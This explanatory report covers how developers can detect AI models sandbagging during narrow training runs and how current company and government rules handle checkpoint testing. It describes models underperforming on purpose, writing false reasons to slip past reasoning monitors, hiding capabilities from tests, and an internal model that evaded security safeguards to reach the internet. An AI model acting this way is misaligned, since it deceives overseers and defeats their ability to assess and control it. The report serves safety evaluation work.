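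Refusal is easier to spot if the developer counts it separately, but in the overall score a rise in refusals can cancel out a gain. Suppose the starting model attempts 80% of the security problems and solves 25% of those, for a score of 20%. If a later checkpoint attempts 50% and solves 40% of those, its score is also 20%.

The third reason is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, either strategically or out of a habit learned in training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes two ways a developer could cause this by accident. An attempt to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and training a model not to refuse may teach it to give poor answers instead. If a run includes safety training of this kind, a mid-run checkpoint could have learned to sandbag without anyone noticing.

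Sandbagging could also last longer on canary tasks than on the tasks used for training. In RLVR on mathematics, a model that deliberately fails a problem loses the reward, so training discourages sandbagging on math. The same run doesn't reward good hacking scores, so sandbagging on hacking tests could persist throughout training.

### Can models underperform on purpose?

Van der Weij and colleagues (2025) gave early demonstrations that leading models instructed or trained to underperform could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026). Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that some models also underperformed without an explicit instruction, in scenarios the researchers had constructed.

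Reading a model's written reasoning catches some sandbagging, but not all of it. Cacioli cites a 2025 experiment in which models sandbagged without alerting a monitor 16% to 36% of the time, by writing false reasons for their answers.

To sandbag strategically, a model has to recognise that it is taking a test. Canary tasks make this fairly easy because they are short and self-contained, with clear right answers. But a checkpoint can't remember earlier tests, which helps the developer. Testing doesn't change the model's parameters, so it could learn about the battery only if text about it got into the training data.

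Anthropic's 2026 safety documents treat both problems as relevant to its newest models. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model could not undermine its own safety assessment, and as part of that argument it considers whether the model notices tests. In April, Anthropic gave sandbagging a separate section in its risk update for Mythos Preview. In a June correction to the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic nevertheless rated the model's alignment risk, the risk that it would act against its developer's intentions, as "very low".

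### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether specialists could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless their input contained a secret trigger. The trigger let the researchers verify that these models still had the ability. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had trained any of the models. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

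In the first phase, the investigators had 160 hours of working time to read answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
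| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Checks based on the models' answers failed. The investigators even wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They probably exaggerated their stated probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

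Whether a model appears to be sandbagging depends heavily on how well it is expected to perform. The investigators took Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model they already had for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look larger.

### One correct answer

The investigators made their breakthrough in the second phase by training on a single example. For each test, they took one correct answer by a stronger Claude model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and the investigators changed their verdict.

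The researchers ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, so they missed Oak. When they did it after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points. Its secret trigger had raised the score by only 13 points, so the larger rise was a poor measure of how much Oak had been hiding.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate science questions after one example, and the small Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same moves and the example contained a winning sequence. A large rise is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, but good evidence that the first score understated what the model could do with very little help.

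The example also had to come from the right test. Training Cedar on a science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on answers from other subjects barely changed Oak's. Equal practice on harmless multiple-choice questions therefore helps to explain a suspicious gain but might not reveal a hidden hacking ability. Training the models to stop refusing didn't help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the other tests generally got worse.

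Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on bringing out a model's full performance, since that is easier than proving that the model was hiding it. This is mostly good news for a canary battery, because a developer can find out whether a checkpoint can hack without knowing why it failed the first time. They would still need to learn why eventually, since a model that deliberately hides one ability may hide others.

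The evidence for this method is modest. Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and the researchers had directly trained them to sandbag. A model that sandbags for its own strategic reasons might be harder to correct. It could, for instance, perform well during the brief training and then underperform again elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, a developer may also have no correct answer to train on.

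### Adding noise

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to add a small amount of random noise to a model's parameters. The noise should damage a real ability, but it might first disrupt a habit of underperforming, which would raise the score. Taylor and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the best score at any noise level by the original score. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well.

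On a test with a score of 40%, those ratios mean rises of about 4 points and 2 points. A difference that small would be very hard to see in one checkpoint. The ratio also uses the best of several scores, so luck pushes it above 1. Noise had worked much better on models that only had an instruction to underperform, roughly doubling their scores.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists test for faked memory loss by asking a set of two-option questions. Someone who really can't remember should get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

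*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the same idea on three small language models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would score 10%. When told to underperform, no model scored below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring certain answer positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. The first two could avoid right answers when Cacioli asked for the least likely option, and their scores then fell as low as 2.4%, so they evidently didn't treat "underperform" as the same request.

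In the follow-up study, Cacioli rotated the answer options to test whether Llama, when told to underperform, was choosing by position or by content. It chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% after rotation. It was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its overall score without the instruction was 38.0%, so telling it to underperform made it better at questions whose answer was at E.

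Llama showed a clear preference for the middle options over the whole test, but the evidence for single questions was weaker. Cacioli had set the threshold beforehand at choosing the same letter on more than half of the questions after rotation, and Llama did so on only 37.3%.

A developer could look for such a preference by measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers over the ten options. If pᵢ is the share of answers at position i, the normalised entropy is:

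−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

This measure equals 1 if the model picks every position equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's value fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was instructed to underperform.

This check takes almost no extra work, but it applies only to multiple-choice questions, and the most dangerous tasks in a battery require the model to write something or take actions. A half-trained model may also favour certain answers for reasons unrelated to hiding a gain, as the Olmo developers found with yes/no questions. A hidden gain is even less likely to show up as a score below chance, because a model that started at 30% and could now score 45% would only have to stay at 30% to hide the improvement.

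### Changing a few attention heads

The most recent method examines a model's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the text. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded the output of every head and linked the heads whose outputs rose and fell together. They then sorted the heads into groups and measured how many links were within a group.

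Heads had fewer links within their groups when the model was underperforming. This happened in all four models with all four grouping methods, although the drops were small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest instruction changed the measure by at most 0.24 points.

Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the missing ability than switching off the same number of random heads, and lowered honest scores by no more than 1.25 points. Training small adjustments to those heads on correct answers worked much better. The table shows scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU for models with an incentive to underperform.

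| Model | No remedy | Noise | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adjusting selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

The ordinary fine-tuning in the table trained a small set of added parameters. Its average results were close to the new method's in most models, but individual results varied more between attempts. On Qwen, the standard deviation over five attempts was 10.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the new method. The lower variation would help a developer compare checkpoints, because noise of 10 points could hide most gains.

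The results were weaker for two Mistral models with a secret trigger trained into them. Adjusting the heads brought both to about 52%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached only 39% and 21%. But putting five worked examples in the prompt produced 58% and 51%. Developers should therefore try good prompts before more elaborate methods, even though prompting failed to expose Cedar.

The poor results from fine-tuning also make Taylor and colleagues' success look less general. The difference may be partly because Niyigaba and colleagues took their training examples from MMLU, while Taylor and colleagues took theirs from the test they wanted to check.

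For a canary battery, attention heads are more promising for recovering a hidden ability than for detecting that a model is hiding one. Niyigaba and colleagues compared the same model under two instructions, with its parameters unchanged. A canary battery compares two checkpoints with different parameters, and ordinary mathematics training might well move the links between heads by a point or two. Niyigaba and colleagues also do not claim that the change in links causes the underperformance.

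### Signals that don't depend on answers

Other methods read a model's internal activity. One is the probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to this activity to distinguish, for example, honest statements from dishonest ones. In the auditing game, probes for deception failed on Oak but gave clearly higher readings on Cedar than on any other model. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on the Cedar result, partly because harmless habits such as double negatives also set them off.

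A more detailed method is to split the activity into thousands of features and try to label each one. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found features for hedging and programming errors that were unusually active in the sandbaggers. But in the original, honest Llama model, the most active feature during the same tests was related to refusing unethical requests, even though the model wasn't refusing anything. An investigator could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging.

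Minder and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. Even on unrelated text, the difference contained clues to what the training data was about. When they added that difference to the model's activity, the model wrote text resembling the training data. A developer could use this method to check whether a supposed mathematics dataset contained something else, such as a large amount of hacking material.

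However, the method reveals the topic of the training but not what the model can now do. Every checkpoint of a narrow run will carry traces of training, whether or not it has gained a dangerous ability. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Their experiments did not cover RLVR.

The *CANARY* detector (2026) has a similar limit despite its name. It looks for contaminated fine-tuning data, so it isn't designed to catch a case where clean mathematics problems make a model better at hacking.

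### Do earlier checkpoints make hiding harder?

The rules of the auditing game barred investigators from comparing a model with the one it came from, which every developer can do. A developer would have known at once that Yew was a small model with normal scores, and would have seen that Cedar did much worse than the model it started as.

Saved checkpoints make it hard for a model to hide an ability that earlier tests have already detected. If a model solves 40% of the hacking tasks at step 300 and 20% at step 400, the developer can compare the two checkpoints item by item and look for what changed. A checkpoint also has no record of earlier checkpoints' answers, so a model that started sandbagging partway through training would struggle to reproduce its old score exactly.

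But a drop in score is poor evidence of hiding, because narrow training often causes real losses. In the auditing game, harmless training in odd habits lowered both Baobab's and Maple's scores on the hacking puzzles by about ten points. The researchers left that test out for those two models because they had no reliable way to tell a lost ability from a hidden one.

A more serious problem is that a hidden gain need not cause any drop in the score. If the starting model already tends to fail hacking tasks, every checkpoint may inherit that tendency. The score could then stay at 20% while the real ability rises from 20% to 50%, and comparing checkpoints wouldn't reveal the gain because none of them has shown it.

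A developer can test for a hidden gain by giving the same brief training to copies of the starting model and the checkpoint. Suppose both score 20% at first. After training on one correct answer, the starting model scores 30% and the checkpoint scores 52%. The starting model's rise is roughly the effect of the example on a model that hasn't gained anything. The checkpoint's extra 22 points suggest that the narrow training added something, although the checkpoint may just have become quicker to learn from examples.

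Both copies need the same number of training steps and the same set of new test items. If the developer keeps the best of ten trained versions, as the investigators did, luck will inflate the result. With independent errors of 3 points, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 4.6 points too high on average. The developer should delete the copies afterwards so that a correct answer to a hacking task never becomes part of the main run.

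This check has to be scheduled in advance, because a hidden gain won't set off the alarm that would normally prompt a closer look. Running it on every task at every checkpoint would be a lot of work. A reasonable compromise is to run it on the most dangerous tasks at the start, middle and end of training, and whenever the score on a dangerous task stays flat while related skills improve.

### Anthropic's case against concealment

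Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that large-scale deliberate concealment is improbable. Its first claim about misalignment is that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, calls this the most important claim in the report because later claims rest on it, including that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds.

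Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview considered several of the skills that concealment would require, including reasoning without writing it down, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. A model that is bad at these is unlikely to hide a gain consistently over hundreds of canary items. This view has some support from Taylor and colleagues, who think current models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably on a regular basis without specific training, although they offer no strong assurance.

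The argument is much less reassuring about sandbagging that training has instilled. Training had made Cedar and Oak underperform automatically, so they didn't need to plan or keep a secret. The argument also doesn't cover poor elicitation, which can hide a gain even in a model that can't deceive.

Testing for covert skills is also circular, because a model that was good at hiding its abilities could hide that skill too. Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might notice tests more often, than it believes. It adds that the relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected.

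Outsiders have had little chance to check the argument. The research organisation METR reviewed this part of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

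The argument also doesn't automatically extend to other models. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1 but excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 because they didn't meet its conditions. A checkpoint that has just gained an unexpected ability may not meet them either.

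## What do developers and regulators require at checkpoints today?

Current rules require little testing at checkpoints. Google compares a newly trained model with an earlier version, but typically only after training finishes. Anthropic used to promise tests at fixed intervals but no longer does. The European Union's code of practice calls for quick tests throughout a model's life but lets each company decide when to run them. Under most of these rules, a company could train a model on coding problems for a few hundred steps without ever checking whether it had become better at hacking.

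### Thresholds and safety buffers

In most company frameworks, the company describes a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless someone adds protections. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below that level and tests its models from time to time. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) calls a dangerous level of capability a Critical Capability Level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google has similar levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for manipulation, and for AI research. It sets its alert thresholds below these levels because a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The buffer between the threshold and the critical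 level therefore has to cover all the capability growth between two assessments, as it would in a canary battery.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's first policy, from September 2023, had it test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms) or every three months, with a sixfold buffer. If a model was just below the alert threshold at one test, it would need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The next test would come after a fourfold increase, when reaching that level would still take 6/4 = 1.5 times as much effective compute.

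The calculation works only if effective compute predicts ability, and in narrow training it may not. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, each of Cheng and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs produced about 6.6 billion tokens, while Qwen3 models saw about 36 trillion in pretraining. By the usual estimates, writing a token and then training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for a pretraining token. The extra compute is then:

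(8 × 6.6 billion)/(6 × 36 trillion) ≈ 0.02%

A model would need about 12,000 such runs to reach a fourfold increase. Yet mathematics training on this scale more than doubled the Qwen model's Pass@1 on the BoxNet puzzles. Developers can use a compute trigger to decide when to test the next big model, but it is practically useless for a small run on an existing one.

### Google's tests after a training run

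Google's full test, the critical capability assessment, takes place before the first external release of a new frontier model. Narrow training doesn't produce a new model by Google's definition, because the result still owes most of its abilities to the original training run. It produces a new version, and Google handles new versions in three steps:

1. When a post-training run ends, Google compares various checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. (Post-training is any training after pretraining, including SFT and RLVR.) It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
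2. It may also run light versions of its early-warning tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the dangerous level.
3. Before releasing the new version, it repeats the full assessment if two conditions hold. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google must believe that the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

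Google calls the first two steps a "material capability change assessment". They are much like a canary battery, since Google runs fairly quick tests on checkpoints to decide whether a longer test is necessary. Google's baseline, the last fully assessed checkpoint, is also well chosen. If ten small training runs each raise a hacking score by 2 points, comparing each version with the one before would probably never raise an alarm, but comparing the final version with Google's baseline would show a rise of 20 points.

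The main weakness is that Google typically makes the comparison after the run ends, so it could find a dangerous gain but would have no warning during training. The framework does provide for risk management on checkpoints "throughout the model development process", but only "as appropriate".

General benchmarks are also a poor substitute for tasks close to a dangerous ability, since a model could become much better at hacking while its benchmark scores barely changed. The light cyber tests might reveal such a gain, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

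The framework also doesn't specify how large a change counts as material, how many questions the tests contain or how often they raise false alarms. Google presumably has some of these figures internally, but without them an outsider can't calculate whether a gain of 10 points would trigger the full assessment or be treated as noise.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1 of the framework has no fixed interval. Google says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if rapid progress makes the buffer too small.

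### How Anthropic gave up fixed intervals

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy came closest to setting a testing schedule for checkpoints. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to cover improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. A narrow run would not have triggered the first rule. The second would eventually have led to a test, but the run could have started and finished between two tests.

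In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Its policy page still lists the problems from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

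This experience is a good reason not to run full evaluations frequently, but a weaker reason not to use canary tasks. Anthropic had one schedule for thorough tests, so it had to choose between speed and quality. Small automated tests between the thorough ones would have avoided that choice.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. It admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish such a buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. But in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic warned that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which strengthens the case for small, frequent tests.

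Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, gives no detailed list of the evaluations that would show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a canary battery. The battery only has to stay the same during a run, so the developer can update it between runs.

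### Reports instead of tests

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July 8, when version 3.4 took effect. The regular schedule now applies to reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Anthropic also promises a separate risk analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
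- It decides that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed. The analysis is due within 30 days of that decision.

Both conditions depend on Anthropic already knowing that a model has changed. The company runs many tests in practice, but the rules on timing don't specify which test should reveal the change or when to run it. A narrow training run would therefore trigger an analysis only after someone noticed its effects.

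These conditions also omit hacking from their specific risks, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. The four capability thresholds in version 3.1 don't include cyberattacks either. A large gain in hacking ability alone, like the one that made Mythos Preview alarming, would therefore not clearly require a separate analysis.

Even a written threshold can leave room for disagreement. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, noting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the April version, AI progress met the threshold if it reached twice the rate expected without AI's help. The July version excludes cases where AI merely keeps overall progress from slowing down.

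METR's outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found this threshold hard to apply. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), Anthropic had said by the end of November that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. A measured score with a fixed limit would leave less room for dispute, although it might measure the wrong thing.

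The August Risk Report adds a review before internal deployment, like the one Anthropic held for Mythos Preview. This review can keep a dangerous model away from employees and automated research systems. But it would not necessarily cover a checkpoint that nobody uses, and it comes too late to show when during training the ability appeared. Anthropic also describes monitoring during training as part of its safeguards against misaligned behaviour. This monitoring might catch a model breaking out of its test environment, but a model can gain hacking ability without misusing it in training.

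### OpenAI, the European Union and California

OpenAI's rules changed in a similar way. Its first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 draft, called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version dropped the compute trigger. It covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them.

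The 2025 framework also covers minor model updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. A canary battery is meant to find this kind of update. But like Anthropic's rule, the framework doesn't prescribe a test for detecting the gain.

The European Union comes closer to requiring tests during training. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

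Companies that follow this chapter have to choose "trigger points" throughout a model's life, explain their choice and run light tests, which can be automated, at each one. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute or the stage of development, among other things. A company could therefore use a canary battery with tests every 100 steps to follow the code. It could also propose testing only at the end of each major stage, but then a narrow run might go untested.

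California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting compute from any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require tests at checkpoints.

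Most of the models in the published transfer experiments were trained with too little compute to reach either law's threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the Californian one. Narrow training would add far too little compute to change this, however much it changed the model's abilities.

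Suppose a company has already assessed a larger model, one large enough for both laws to cover, and then trains a copy on coding problems for 200 steps. The outcome depends mostly on whether the company releases the trained copy.

| Rules | If the copy stays inside the company | If the company releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Probably a comparison on general benchmarks after the run | The same comparison, then a full assessment if both conditions hold |
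| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk analysis only if staff use the copy and Anthropic decides that it poses significantly greater risks | A risk analysis if Anthropic considers the copy significantly more capable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests if the copy is an agent that substantially advances the frontier | Tests, at least if the gain is unexpectedly large |
| EU code, July 2025 | Light tests if the run reaches one of the company's trigger points | The same, and a full reassessment if the change undermines the earlier one |
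| California, SB 53 | No specific test | A published report if the change counts as substantial |

A company that never releases a model could still use it for research or security work, or lose it to thieves. A canary battery would test the copy that is used or stolen.

### Would an alarm stop training?

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, but training does not automatically stop. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it can change the alert threshold. This is sensible when an old test has become too easy, but it could also let a company explain away a real warning. Writing down in advance what evidence would justify a change would make that less likely.

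Google requires protections against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the critical level for cyberattacks. It doesn't require those protections for internal use or further training, although it does require adequate security for the model's weights. Training could therefore continue to step 400 even if a test at step 300 showed that the model had reached the critical level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company abandoned that approach for a weaker commitment in 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

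The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. The company can also pause whenever it chooses. If a canary task raised an alarm for hacking during an ordinary coding run, the decision to pause would be entirely Anthropic's.

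In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI gives the rewrite a mixed review. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. Publishing canary scores would give outsiders something more definite to check.

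### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the delay is meant to strengthen security and improve alignment. Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and denied that a specific incident or concern had prompted it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

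Tests on checkpoints of the delayed model can't have caused this decision, because pretraining had not begun. Results from earlier models may have influenced it, but the public explanation doesn't mention an alarm or a crossed threshold. The delay shows that a leading company is willing to postpone training for safety reasons despite some competitive disadvantage, but not that it would stop a run partway through because of a canary score.

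Anthropic had also delayed the use of models it had already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on two such decisions. The company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not good enough. It also limited one frontier model's internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei doesn't say whether any of this testing took place during training.

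(Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. The Associated Press, Axios and The Next Web all report that it applies to pretraining.)

OpenAI provides a closer example of a warning that affected training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That warning came from something the model had already done, whereas a canary battery is supposed to reveal the necessary skills earlier, under controlled conditions.

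Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at improving future models. The wait would give staff time to test the model thoroughly. It begins only after training, however, and would apply to a narrow run only if Anthropic judged that the resulting model had advanced the frontier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a US law, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of AI development. According to Constantin, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei also suggests blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Enforcing such a rule during training would require measuring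 capabilities before the run ended. The law would also have to define when further training turns an existing model into a new one. Otherwise, a company could add a dangerous ability through a series of small runs without ever having to assess the risks.
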